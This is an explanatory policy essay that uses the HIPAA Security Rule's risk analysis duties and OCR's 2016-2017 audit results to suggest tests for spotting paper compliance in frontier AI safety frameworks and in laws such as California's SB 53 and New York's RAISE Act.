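# Telling Real Risk Assessment from Paperwork in Frontier AI Safety Laws: Lessons from HIPAA

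## The two legal duties and what paper compliance means

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a 1996 United States federal law that, among other things, directs the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set standards for the security of patients' health information. HHS proposed them in August 1998, received about 2,350 public comments, and published the final regulation, the HIPAA Security Rule, on 20 February 2003. Most organisations had until April 2005 to comply. The rule, which is still in force, mainly requires each organisation to work out for itself what could go wrong with the data it holds and then do something about it. Lawmakers have since begun to require much the same of companies that build the most capable AI models.

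The rule protects electronic protected health information (ePHI), meaning identifiable patient data that an organisation stores or transmits electronically. It does not cover paper records or conversations. It applies to covered entities, which are health plans, health care clearinghouses (which process billing data), and providers that send health information electronically in standard transactions such as insurance claims. It also applies to business associates, the contractors that handle ePHI on a covered entity's behalf. In 2003 the rule bound contractors only through their contracts, but the HITECH Act of 2009 made them directly liable. These organisations vary enormously in size, as HHS points out in its summary of the rule. A covered entity may be a tiny practice or an insurer operating in several states, and a business associate may be one person typing up doctors' dictation or a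 major cloud company. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR), part of HHS, enforces the rule against all of them.

### Risk analysis and risk management

Both duties are in section 164.308(a)(1)(ii) of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The government's online edition, eCFR, gives the current text under *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information*. Paragraph (A), risk analysis, requires "an accurate and thorough assessment" of the risks to the ePHI an organisation holds and the weaknesses that leave it exposed. The assessment must cover the data's confidentiality (unauthorised people cannot see it), integrity (nobody has altered or destroyed it without authority) and availability (authorised people can get at it when they need it). Paragraph (B), risk management, requires security measures "sufficient to reduce risks and vulnerabilities to a reasonable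 and appropriate level".

An organisation can break either duty while keeping the other. A hospital that buys firewalls without asking where its patient data is stored has skipped the risk analysis, while one that completes an excellent analysis but doesn't act on it has skipped the risk management. Neither duty demands perfection. When choosing measures, an organisation must consider its size and capabilities, its existing technology, the cost, and the probability and seriousness of the risks. *Health Insurance Reform Security Standards* (2003) contains the final rule and its official commentary. In it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the HHS agency that issued the rule, agreed that no system is totally secure but warned that cost "is not meant to free covered entities from this responsibility".

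Much of the rest of the rule depends on the risk analysis. Many of the specific safeguards are "addressable", meaning that an organisation must adopt them if they are reasonable and appropriate in its circumstances. If one is not, the organisation must write down why and use an equivalent measure where one is reasonable. Encryption is addressable. So are formal procedures for ending a departing employee's access, because, as CMS explained, a solo doctor whose only staff member is a spouse may not need them. Organisations rely largely on the risk analysis to decide which safeguards are reasonable, so if it misses a risk, managers can sincerely document that they do not need the safeguard against it.

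### The vocabulary and the required elements

The rule does not define risk, threat or vulnerability. OCR defined them in its 2010 guidance on risk analysis, which HHS still publishes. OCR borrowed heavily from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security guidelines for other federal agencies.

A vulnerability is a flaw or weakness in a system's design, implementation, procedures or controls that could be triggered by accident or exploited on purpose. A threat is the potential for a person or thing, such as a burglar, a careless clerk, a flood or a power cut, to trigger or exploit a vulnerability. Likelihood is the probability that a particular threat will trigger or exploit a particular vulnerability, and impact is the size of the resulting harm. Risk is a function of likelihood and impact. Each risk pairs one threat with one vulnerability, so "hackers"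 or "laptops" alone are not risks in this sense.

Suppose a clinic's nurses take home laptops with unencrypted disks. Theft is the threat, and the lack of encryption is the vulnerability. The risk depends on how often the clinic can expect to lose a laptop and how much harm results when a stranger reads the records on it. Encrypting the disks doesn't stop thieves from stealing laptops, but it removes most of the vulnerability. The risk that remains is called the residual risk.

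OCR's definition of risk, adapted from NIST, is about impact on the organisation, including "net mission impact" and legal liability. It counts harm to patients, such as the leak of a diagnosis, only indirectly. Harm to a hospital and harm to its patients may be fairly closely linked, but most victims of a catastrophe involving an AI model would probably have no connection with the developer. An AI risk assessment therefore has to state whose losses it counts.

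OCR expects every risk analysis, whatever its method, to contain nine elements:

1. Scope: the analysis covers all ePHI that the organisation creates, receives, maintains or transmits, in every electronic medium and location.
2. Data collection: the organisation finds out where its ePHI is, through interviews, document reviews or other means, and records the answer.
3. Threats and vulnerabilities: it identifies and documents the threats it can reasonably anticipate and the weaknesses they could exploit.
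4. Current security measures: it records which safeguards exist and whether staff have configured them properly and actually use them.
5. Likelihood: it estimates the probability of each combination of threat and vulnerability.
6. Impact: it assesses how bad each outcome would be, in words, in numbers or in both.
7. Level of risk: it assigns a level to each combination, for instance by averaging likelihood and impact, and lists corrective actions.
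8. Documentation: it writes the analysis down, in any format, for use in risk management.
9. Periodic review: it updates the analysis as technology, staff, ownership or threats change. The rule sets no interval.

None of this prescribes a method. HHS states that no single method guarantees compliance, so one organisation may rate its risks high, medium and low while another estimates losses in dollars. This openness was deliberate. The 1998 proposal contained 69 detailed "implementation features", which many commenters called too burdensome. CMS made 13 of them mandatory, including risk analysis and risk management, and worded the standards as generically as it could. It explained that the regulated organisations differed too much in size, technology and risk for one set of solutions to fit them all, and that technology was changing too fast for specific requirements to last.

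Several commenters warned at the time that letting each organisation determine its own rules would create procedural burdens "without any substantive benefit to security". Others complained that the real standards had been left to the discretion of the organisations they were meant to bind. CMS answered that the overwhelming majority of commenters supported its approach, and that organisations could make "only their own technology choices". Neither answer fully meets the objection. The commenters included hospitals and insurers, which could be expected to like flexibility. And besides choosing technology, an organisation that performs its own risk analysis decides which threats to consider, how to rate them and, within limits, which risks to accept.

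### Why lawmakers leave the assessment to the firm

Recent laws on frontier AI share this structure. A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, must assess the catastrophic risks of its models using a method it largely chooses, and manage the risks it finds.

Scholars of regulation call such duties management-based regulation. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes three points at which a government can intervene in a firm's work. It can prescribe the technology or steps the firm must use. It can set a result the firm must achieve, such as a limit on emissions. Or it can require the firm to plan, which means identifying hazards, choosing controls, monitoring them and correcting failures. Management-based regulation is the last of these, and the paper's examples come from food processing, chemical plants and pollution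 prevention.

Their argument for it is mainly about cost and knowledge. Prescribing technology works when firms are similar and their technology is stable, because a regulator can then require one good solution of them all. Setting results works when the regulator can measure them cheaply. Neither condition held in meat inspection. Plants and processes varied too much for a uniform rule, and American inspectors traditionally judged carcasses by sight and smell, a routine known as "poke and sniff" that detects microbes poorly. So in 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry processors to analyse their own production lines, find the points where they could control contamination, and set limits there. The people who run a plant know it better than a visiting inspector does, and they may also take rules they wrote themselves more seriously.

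Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply this argument to AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that AI systems are too varied and change too quickly for fixed rules, that many of the harms are hard to specify in advance, and that management-based regulation is becoming the main approach in new AI laws around the world. CMS wrote something very similar about health care in 2003. The point about variety is weaker for frontier AI, because only a few companies train such models and they do it in broadly similar ways. But the speed of change and the difficulty of measuring results are reason enough for management-based regulation. A regulator can measure *Salmonella* in a sample of meat, but it can't wait to count catastrophes before deciding whether a developer's precautions were adequate.

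### Why the same duties invite paper compliance

Paper compliance means producing the required documents without doing the analysis or taking the action they are supposed to record. Coglianese and Crum warn that without continuing oversight, firms may "go through the motions" and write their plans purely as a formality. The incentives are enough to cause this even when the people involved aren't bad. Coglianese and Lazer set out those incentives in a small model that fits the two HIPAA duties fairly well.

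A firm first decides whether to plan (risk analysis), at a cost *C*, and then whether to act on the plan (risk management). Planning reveals a payoff *M*, the firm's own net gain from acting, which may be negative. The firm expects a penalty *P1* if it does not plan, and a penalty *P2* if it plans but does not act. Once it has planned, it will act only if *M* is greater than −*P2*, meaning that any net loss from acting is smaller than the penalty for not acting. Before planning, it compares the payoff it expects, minus *C*, with −*P1*.

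If private and public interests overlap enough, a planning duty alone may be enough. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write reduction plans but not to carry them out, yet in one survey about 80 per cent of facilities reported implementing at least some of the projects they had identified. But Coglianese and Lazer think that in the most likely case, neither planning nor acting pays for itself. The regulator then has to enforce both, because if *P2* is close to zero, the firm writes a plan and does not carry it out.

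Raising *P2* can discourage a firm from planning. Suppose a firm sees a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal an improvement worth $1 million to it. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now add a 10 per cent chance that planning will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, on which the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million. This adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the firm expects to lose $100,000 even before paying for the planning, and would rather not plan. A law can require it to plan, but making it plan thoroughly is harder. Coglianese and Lazer note that a firm in this position has reason to treat planning as "a paper exercise" so that costly and effective measures never come up.

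The law's effect then depends on what *P1* punishes in practice. An inspector can check in minutes whether a document exists, has a recent date and contains the expected headings. Judging whether it is accurate and thorough takes knowledge of the system, and the law left the assessment to the firm precisely because the regulator lacked that knowledge. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, according to which food inspectors stationed in meat plants typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans they were supposed to check. Documents also take the firm little effort to produce. Filling in a template is far quicker than tracing every copy of a hospital's patient data, and the two results can look much alike to an inspector who sees only the documents. The next section uses OCR's audits to examine how often organisations under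 HIPAA did only the paperwork.

### Symbolic and substantive adoption

Sociologists had described the general pattern long before the Security Rule. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because the society around them expects them to, and that conforming brings legitimacy, resources and better prospects of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work. Where a structure does not help, the organisation can keep it and go on working as before. This separation between formal structures and what people actually do is called decoupling. Meyer and Rowan wrote that "a logic of confidence and good faith" then takes the place of inspection and evaluation.

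Later researchers turned decoupling into a distinction between two ways of adopting a practice. In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, a 2017 study of data breaches in US hospitals, Angst, Block and colleagues call adoption substantive when the practice is tightly integrated with the organisation's core operations, and symbolic when it serves mainly to win outside approval. They compare symbolic adoption to a house with an alarm company's sticker on the window but no alarm. Their examples from computer security are less clear-cut, because each involves real technology: an outdated encryption protocol, a system not connected to the others, and software that staff have not learned to use. They therefore treat symbolic and substantive adoption as the ends of a continuum, and stress that it is hard to observe directly where an organisation lies on it.

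The sticker at least deters some burglars. A risk assessment that nobody acts on does not deter someone attacking a hospital's network, because the attacker has not read it. Its readers are the regulator, the insurer, the board and perhaps the organisation's own managers, who may come to believe what it says.

### Three tests

Outsiders usually cannot see how an organisation works from day to day, but they can often see the assessment and some of what followed from it. Three questions help place an assessment on the continuum, and each has a basis in the HIPAA duties.

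One test of a risk assessment is whether it is specific to the system. Paragraph (A) concerns the ePHI that this organisation holds, which is why OCR's elements begin with scope and finding the data. A crude check is to replace the organisation's name with a competitor's. If every sentence is still as true, the assessment describes the industry rather than the organisation. For an AI developer, the system is a particular model and its safeguards, in the form customers will use.

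A risk assessment should be supported by evidence. The duty is to be accurate as well as thorough, and OCR expects an organisation to establish whether its safeguards are properly configured and in use, which a written policy cannot show. A "low" likelihood rating without evidence is an opinion, though it may be correct, so a reader should be able to trace any rating to something checkable, such as a configuration record, a test result or an incident log.

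A real risk assessment could change a decision, which links paragraph (A) to paragraph (B). It doesn't have to change one, because an honest analysis may find that existing measures suffice. CMS acknowledged in 2003 that a provider with appropriate protections already in place would only need to document them, reassess them periodically and make sure that staff applied them. But there should be some possible result that would have led to spending, delay or refusal, preferably one that the organisation named before it knew the answer. Some AI developers write such results into their policies as capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

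The clinic with the laptops shows that an assessment can pass some of the tests and fail others. Its entire assessment might be that portable devices may be lost or stolen, that the likelihood is medium and the impact high, and that staff should follow the security policy. That fails all three tests. Suppose instead that the clinic lists its fourteen laptops, checks each one, finds five without encryption, and notes that a nurse lost one last year. This assessment is specific and rests on evidence. But if staff take the five unencrypted laptops home that evening as usual, and nobody has the authority or budget to stop them, the assessment still fails the third test, and the clinic has documented a specific risk without acting on it.

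An assessment can pass all three tests and still be wrong. The clinic may have handled its laptops well but overlooked the old server in the basement. The tests show whether an assessment gives people something they can rely on, argue with and correct.

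## How to recognise a paper risk assessment

In 2016 and 2017, OCR asked 104 randomly chosen organisations to prove that they had analysed and managed the risks to their patient data, and most could not. HHS's *2016-2017 HIPAA Audits Industry Report* (2020) gives the ratings and describes what some organisations submitted as proof. Those documents show what paper compliance looks like to a reviewer, and several have counterparts in the policies that AI companies publish.

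### What the auditors found

OCR audited 166 covered entities and 41 business associates, but did not audit any of them on every requirement. It randomly assigned 103 of the covered entities to questions about privacy notices, patients' access to their records and breach notices, and the other 63 to questions about risk analysis and risk management. It also audited all 41 business associates on those two security duties, so 104 organisations were audited on them in total.

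These were desk audits. Each organisation had ten business days to upload documents to an online portal, and auditors compared them with a published protocol. For risk analysis, OCR asked for the current and earlier analyses, the policies for conducting them, and evidence that the responsible staff had access to the analysis and kept it up to date. For risk management, it also asked for evidence that the security measures were in place. Organisations saw draft findings and could reply before OCR issued the final report.

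Auditors gave a 1 for full compliance and a 2 if an organisation substantially met the criteria and could show it had put its policies into practice. A 3 meant the organisation had tried but done too little, or had misunderstood the requirement. A 4 meant negligible effort, and HHS gives the example of policies copied straight from an association's template. A 5 meant no evidence of a serious attempt.

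| Duty and group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Share rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis, 63 covered entities | 0 | 9 | 20 | 21 | 13 | 14% |
| Risk analysis, 41 business associates | 3 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 17% |
| Risk management, 63 covered entities | 2 | 2 | 15 | 28 | 16 | 6% |
| Risk management, 41 business associates | 0 | 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 12% |

On risk management, 94 per cent of covered entities and 88 per cent of business associates received ratings of 3 to 5, and no covered entity earned the top rating of 1 on risk analysis.

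The auditors gave many good ratings on duties that an outsider can check by looking at a date or a link. Of the 103 covered entities in the other group, 67 earned a 1 for sending breach notices on time and 59 for posting their privacy notice prominently on their website. But only two earned a 1 for the content of the privacy notice, even though HHS publishes a model they could have copied. Some of the poor ratings on risk analysis therefore probably come from general neglect of the rules, not from the kind of duty OCR audited.

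The sample also leans towards small organisations. Half of the 166 covered entities were individual practitioners or their practices, and only 25 were hospitals. A frontier developer has far more staff and money than a doctor's office, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages among AI companies. How organisations failed is more useful for judging AI assessments than the failure rate.

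### The gap between analysing risks and managing them

Of the 104 organisations, 16 rated 1 or 2 on risk analysis but only nine on risk management. HHS gives two explanations. Most organisations had no proper risk analysis, so they could not connect their security plans to any identified risk and largely failed on risk management too. Others identified risks but did not respond to them. Some organisations included encryption in their own repair plans but never installed it or took unreasonably long to do so.

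The second kind of failure happened in at least seven of the 16 organisations that analysed their risks adequately. Nine covered entities did adequately on analysis but only four did on management, so at least five must have analysed their risks adequately and then managed them inadequately. The same subtraction gives at least two business associates. The numbers are small, but they fit what Coglianese and Lazer's model predicts when the penalty for inaction is low.

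Part of the gap may come from the audit method. A risk analysis is a document, so an organisation that has one can upload it. Proving within ten business days that every laptop in a hospital is encrypted takes more work, so some organisations may have managed their risks better than they could show. That would not explain the cases in which organisations had planned to encrypt but had not done it.

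### What organisations sent as proof

The table lists four kinds of document that HHS describes. For each, it shows which test the document fails (being specific to the system, supported by evidence, or able to change a decision) and gives a better request.

| What the organisation sent | Test it fails | What to ask for instead |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated papers, such as a description of a patient's prescription coverage, a document on pharmacy fraud, or a code-of-conduct sign-off page | Specific: they do not concern the security of the organisation's ePHI | A list of every system that holds ePHI, and the rated risks for one system that the reviewer picks |
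| A third party's template policy manual, with no sign of local review or use | Specific, and supported by evidence | The changes staff made to the template and their reasons, plus dated records of staff following it |
| Records of a security vendor's work, with no risk analysis behind it | Able to change a decision: nobody chose the work in response to an assessment | The risk that each service is meant to reduce, and the ePHI that the vendor's work does not cover |
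| A repair plan that nobody carried out | Able to change a decision | A named owner, a deadline, a budget, and a configuration record showing that the work is finished |

The unrelated documents are the easiest to spot. They may also be the least likely to be meant to deceive, since an organisation trying to mislead an auditor is unlikely to submit a conflict-of-interest form as its risk assessment.

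Templates need more care, because starting from one is sensible. HHS offers a risk assessment tool and model notices. It objected to the manuals because they contained no evidence of "entity-specific review or revision" or that anyone had put them into practice. A reviewer who can get the blank template should compare it with what the organisation submitted and concentrate on the differences.

The vendor records are the hardest to judge because they can be genuine. A log of software updates and network scans describes real work on a particular clinic's computers, and anyone can check it, so it could pass the first two tests. But monthly network scans don't protect the unencrypted laptops that nurses take home, and without a risk analysis, nobody has asked whether the laptops are the bigger problem. Many organisations wrongly assumed that buying a security product satisfied the whole Security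 Rule. Others paid outside firms to do the risk analysis, and HHS found that those firms frequently failed to meet the requirements too. The organisation is legally responsible in either case.

A document written for another purpose can also mislead. Some organisations submitted reviews that they had prepared for a federal incentive programme and that covered only part of their ePHI.

Asking for earlier versions helps with all of these. One small provider sent OCR an inadequate analysis from 2010, a much better one from 2013 and a comprehensive one from 2015. Its small size did not prevent a good analysis. The sequence also gave the auditors evidence that people had gone back to their work and improved it, which a single polished document could not have provided.

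### Whether the organisations were only confused

A poor rating does not prove bad faith. Of the 56 organisations that replied to OCR's draft findings on risk analysis, 20 said they had misread the law or the document request, and so had sent too little or nothing. Another 28 accepted the findings or adopted the recommendations. On risk management, 20 of 53 gave the same explanation. If these explanations are true, the audits may have measured how well organisations understood what OCR was asking for.

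If all 20 had an adequate risk analysis and merely failed to send it, adding them to the 16 that did well would give 36 of 104, or 35 per cent, so about two thirds would still have fallen short. This assumption is generous, because HHS does not separate organisations that misread the request, which may have had a good analysis, from those that misread the law, which probably never did one. On the other hand, 48 organisations did not reply at all, and some of them may also have been confused.

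Some evidence suggests that the confusion was real. Eighty-nine per cent of covered entities did poorly on patients' right of access to their records, but only one of the 74 that replied blamed a misreading of the rule. If misunderstanding were just an excuse, more of them would probably have used it there too. An open-ended duty to assess risk does seem harder to understand than a rule with a 30-day deadline.

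But OCR had published its guidance on risk analysis in 2010, and its on-site audits in 2012 had already found the same weaknesses. Roger Severino, then OCR's director, plainly thought organisations weren't trying hard enough. In HHS's *OCR Issues Audit Report on Health Care Industry Compliance* (2020), he promised to continue enforcement "until health care entities get serious about identifying security risks". The ratings don't show how much of the problem was confusion and how much was indifference. Patient records on a forgotten server are equally exposed either way, but the regulator needs to know the cause because clearer instructions do little for an organisation that is indifferent rather than confused.

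### The same signs in frontier AI frameworks

A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than double the number at the start of the year. A framework corresponds to the policies and procedures that OCR asked for under HIPAA, and an assessment of one particular model corresponds to the risk analysis. A company that offers its framework as proof that it has assessed a model is therefore doing much the same as the clinics that sent in policy manuals.

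The most detailed grading of these documents comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups:

- Risk identification: how the company finds known and unknown risks and works out how they could lead to harm.
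- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and which measurable thresholds follow from that.
- Risk treatment: which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who can object, and who audits.

Each criterion has a checklist and a scale from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (the highest possible standard). Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the first scores and two more reviewed them. They published their reasoning for every score.

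Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. G42, an Emirati company, came third with 24 per cent, though SaferAI had helped to write its framework. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so every company could improve a good deal by borrowing from its competitors. Because the benchmark is deliberately aspirational, a score of 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what safety requires.

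The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published more recent grades in July 2026 in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). A panel of independent experts graded nine companies, partly on their safety frameworks, using SaferAI's indicators but deciding for themselves how to weight them.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall score | Future of Life Institute, grade for safety frameworks |
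|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

Four other companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had no published framework for the panel to grade, and each received a D- or an F.

**Specific to the system.** The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) observes that companies' frameworks resemble one another, with similar risks and similar methods of testing. This is weak evidence of a paper assessment, because the companies build similar models. A better sign is whether a company explains why it chose those risks and how each could lead to harm. Most of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded did not explain why they left certain risks out. Only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios, such as the steps by which someone might use a model to design a biological weapon.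 AI companies now have templates too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), for example, runs from risk identification to the "promotion of a healthy risk culture". A reviewer can compare a company's framework with it, as suggested for the clinics' manuals.

**Supported by evidence.** Companies often define a capability threshold in words such as "meaningful uplift", a significant increase in what a would-be attacker could do, without saying how much is meaningful. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10 per cent or less for quantitative capability thresholds. OpenAI gave one of the few concrete thresholds. For AI that speeds up its own development, it is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company scored above 10 per cent for measurable targets for the safeguards on deployed models, such as a maximum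 success rate for users trying to get round them. A company that has not fixed a number in advance can respond to a worrying test result by deciding that the threshold must have been higher. The reviewer should ask for the test result and the threshold as written before the test.

**A real assessment can change a decision.** Ten of the 12 companies earned at least half marks for describing how they decide whether to release a model, but none earned more than half for committing to halt development if its safeguards prove insufficient. xAI wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The panel convened by the Future of Life Institute criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, and could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the executives. A reviewer should ask who can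 say no, and should ask for an example of a model that the company delayed, restricted or changed because of an assessment.

### How frameworks change between versions

Comparing versions is as useful with AI companies as it was with clinics. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework defined one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling, over 2020 to 2024 rates. Version 3.0 mentions only acceleration "from historical rates". xAI's draft framework included specific capability thresholds, but the company removed them from the final version of August 2025. It had released Grok 4 a month earlier, and Stelling and colleagues report that the model's results on hacking tests exceed the draft thresholds. Such changes may be justified, since a first attempt at a threshold can easily be wrong. But neither company explained its changes, so outsiders cannot tell whether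 it was correcting a mistake or removing an obstacle.

Anthropic did explain a larger change, which was to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. The score of 34 per cent refers to version 2.2 of its policy, under which the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in February 2026 without that commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the main justification was that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that Anthropic would fall behind if it slowed down. This may be right as strategy, but it also means that a finding of inadequate safeguards no longer obliges the company to stop, so its assessments have lost one of their possible consequences. The Future of Life Institute found that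 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause.

### What grades for documents leave out

Despite low marks, some companies have changed decisions because of their assessments. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported stronger protections for new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon, as Bengio and colleagues describe. By contrast, xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

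A company can therefore be better or worse than its framework, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They also scored whether a framework contains a commitment, and could not judge how well the company would carry it out. A company gets credit for a capability threshold even if it has set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model, and for an outside audit even if it picks an auditor without the necessary expertise. Rankings also depend on what the graders look at. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in the SaferAI study, which rewards explicit commitments, but the panel ranked Meta lower.

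Public grades may encourage companies to improve their written policies without changing how they work, because adding a sentence to a policy is easier. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Those companies may have better ideas, or they may find strict promises easy to make because their models are unlikely to reach the capabilities at which the promises would restrict them.

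OCR's auditors also worked from documents, but they could request internal ones and proof that measures were in place. The graders of AI frameworks rely mainly on what companies choose to publish or disclose in surveys, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors secure access to non-public information, which would let them check a developer's claims against its records.

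## Writing the duty so that it demands a real assessment

An auditor with full access to a company's records still needs a legal standard to compare them with, and the wording of that standard determines what a regulator can prove. Legislators have four main options. A law can set an outcome standard, as HIPAA does by requiring an accurate and thorough risk analysis while letting the organisation choose its method. It can list what the assessment must contain. It can require the company to publish its own framework and follow it. Or it can set fixed technical minimums, such as encryption on every laptop, that apply regardless of the assessment's findings.

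The table applies each option to the clinic whose nurses take laptops home.

| Standard | What OCR would have to show | How the clinic could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and thorough assessment | The clinic missed a risk that a careful analysis would have found, such as the old server in the basement | Write a long analysis and hope that OCR never hears of the server |
| Required contents | An item is missing, such as a likelihood rating for theft | Put generic text under every heading |
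| The clinic's own published framework | The clinic promised to encrypt laptops before they leave the building, and five left unencrypted | Promise only to "consider encryption where appropriate" |
| Fixed technical minimums | A laptop has no encryption | Encrypt every device and never ask who knows the passwords |

The outcome standard covers the most, including risks that no legislator thought of, but it is also the hardest to enforce. OCR has to find out about the server, perhaps only after someone has stolen the data on it, and then persuade a judge that a careful analysis would have caught the problem. OCR doesn't have to make that argument about an unencrypted laptop, but an organisation that knows exactly what the regulator checks can do those things and nothing else. A duty to follow one's own framework is weaker still in one respect, because the company chooses the commitments it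 can be held to.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It combines required contents with a duty to follow one's own framework. Its main duties fall on large frontier developers, which have trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and which had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework describing how it approaches ten matters:

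1. National and international standards and industry best practice.
2. Thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk.
3. Safeguards chosen on the basis of those judgements.
4. Review of the assessments and safeguards before the company deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house.
5. The use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards.
6. Updates to the framework.
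7. Protection of unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft and tampering.
8. Critical safety incidents.
9. Internal governance to make sure that all this happens.
10. Risks from the developer's own use of its models, including a model that gets round human oversight.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model evading control, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Unlike the HIPAA guidance, this definition counts harm to anyone, and it expressly excludes falls in share value.

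SB 53 does not require the assessment to be accurate or thorough. It does not limit how high a developer may set its thresholds or require the tests behind them to be sound. A developer could probably satisfy the fifth item by writing that it uses outside evaluators when it thinks they would help.

Three other duties do more to expose a poor assessment. When a large developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card, which OpenAI calls a system card, can serve as this report. "Deploy" means making the model available to third parties, so a model used only by the company's staff needs no report. For internal use, the developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment, every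 three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment.

SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no explanation when they loosened their thresholds in 2025. The act would require them to justify any material change, but it sets no standard for how good the justification must be.

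SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. The ban may be the act's best tool against paper compliance, because a company that publishes a reassuring summary of an assessment it hardly carried out has misled its readers even if its framework is too vague to violate. To prove this, the Attorney General needs to know what happened inside the company, which is one reason the act protects employees who report violations.

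The good-faith exception covers only statements. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework is liable for up to $1 million per violation, even if it believed it was complying.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature first passed something closer to an outcome standard. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act it approved in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

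The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole text with one modelled on California's and dropped the ban on unreasonable risk. That ban would have let a prosecutor argue that a developer's thresholds were too high, whatever its framework contained. But a developer could not have known beforehand which models a court would find unreasonably risky, and no court had decided such a case.

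The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten matters, whereas California's law asks how the developer "approaches" them. No court has yet ruled on whether the difference matters, but a prosecutor could use it to challenge a one-sentence answer. Under the New York act, a developer also needs the state's agreement to submit the summaries on a schedule other than every three months.

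The larger difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can make regulations under the act, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. California gave no agency a comparable power over what frameworks contain. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in May 2026, would order the department to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, aimed at preventing "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill would bring back much of the abandoned outcome standard, but through regulations that developers could read in advance.

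The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Public.Law's copy of the codified text, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, had the same wording and date when checked on 24 October 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois has since enacted a third law of this kind, which adds yearly independent audits. Its framework and audit duties begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

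### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Article 55 requires the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. The developer must also evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave.

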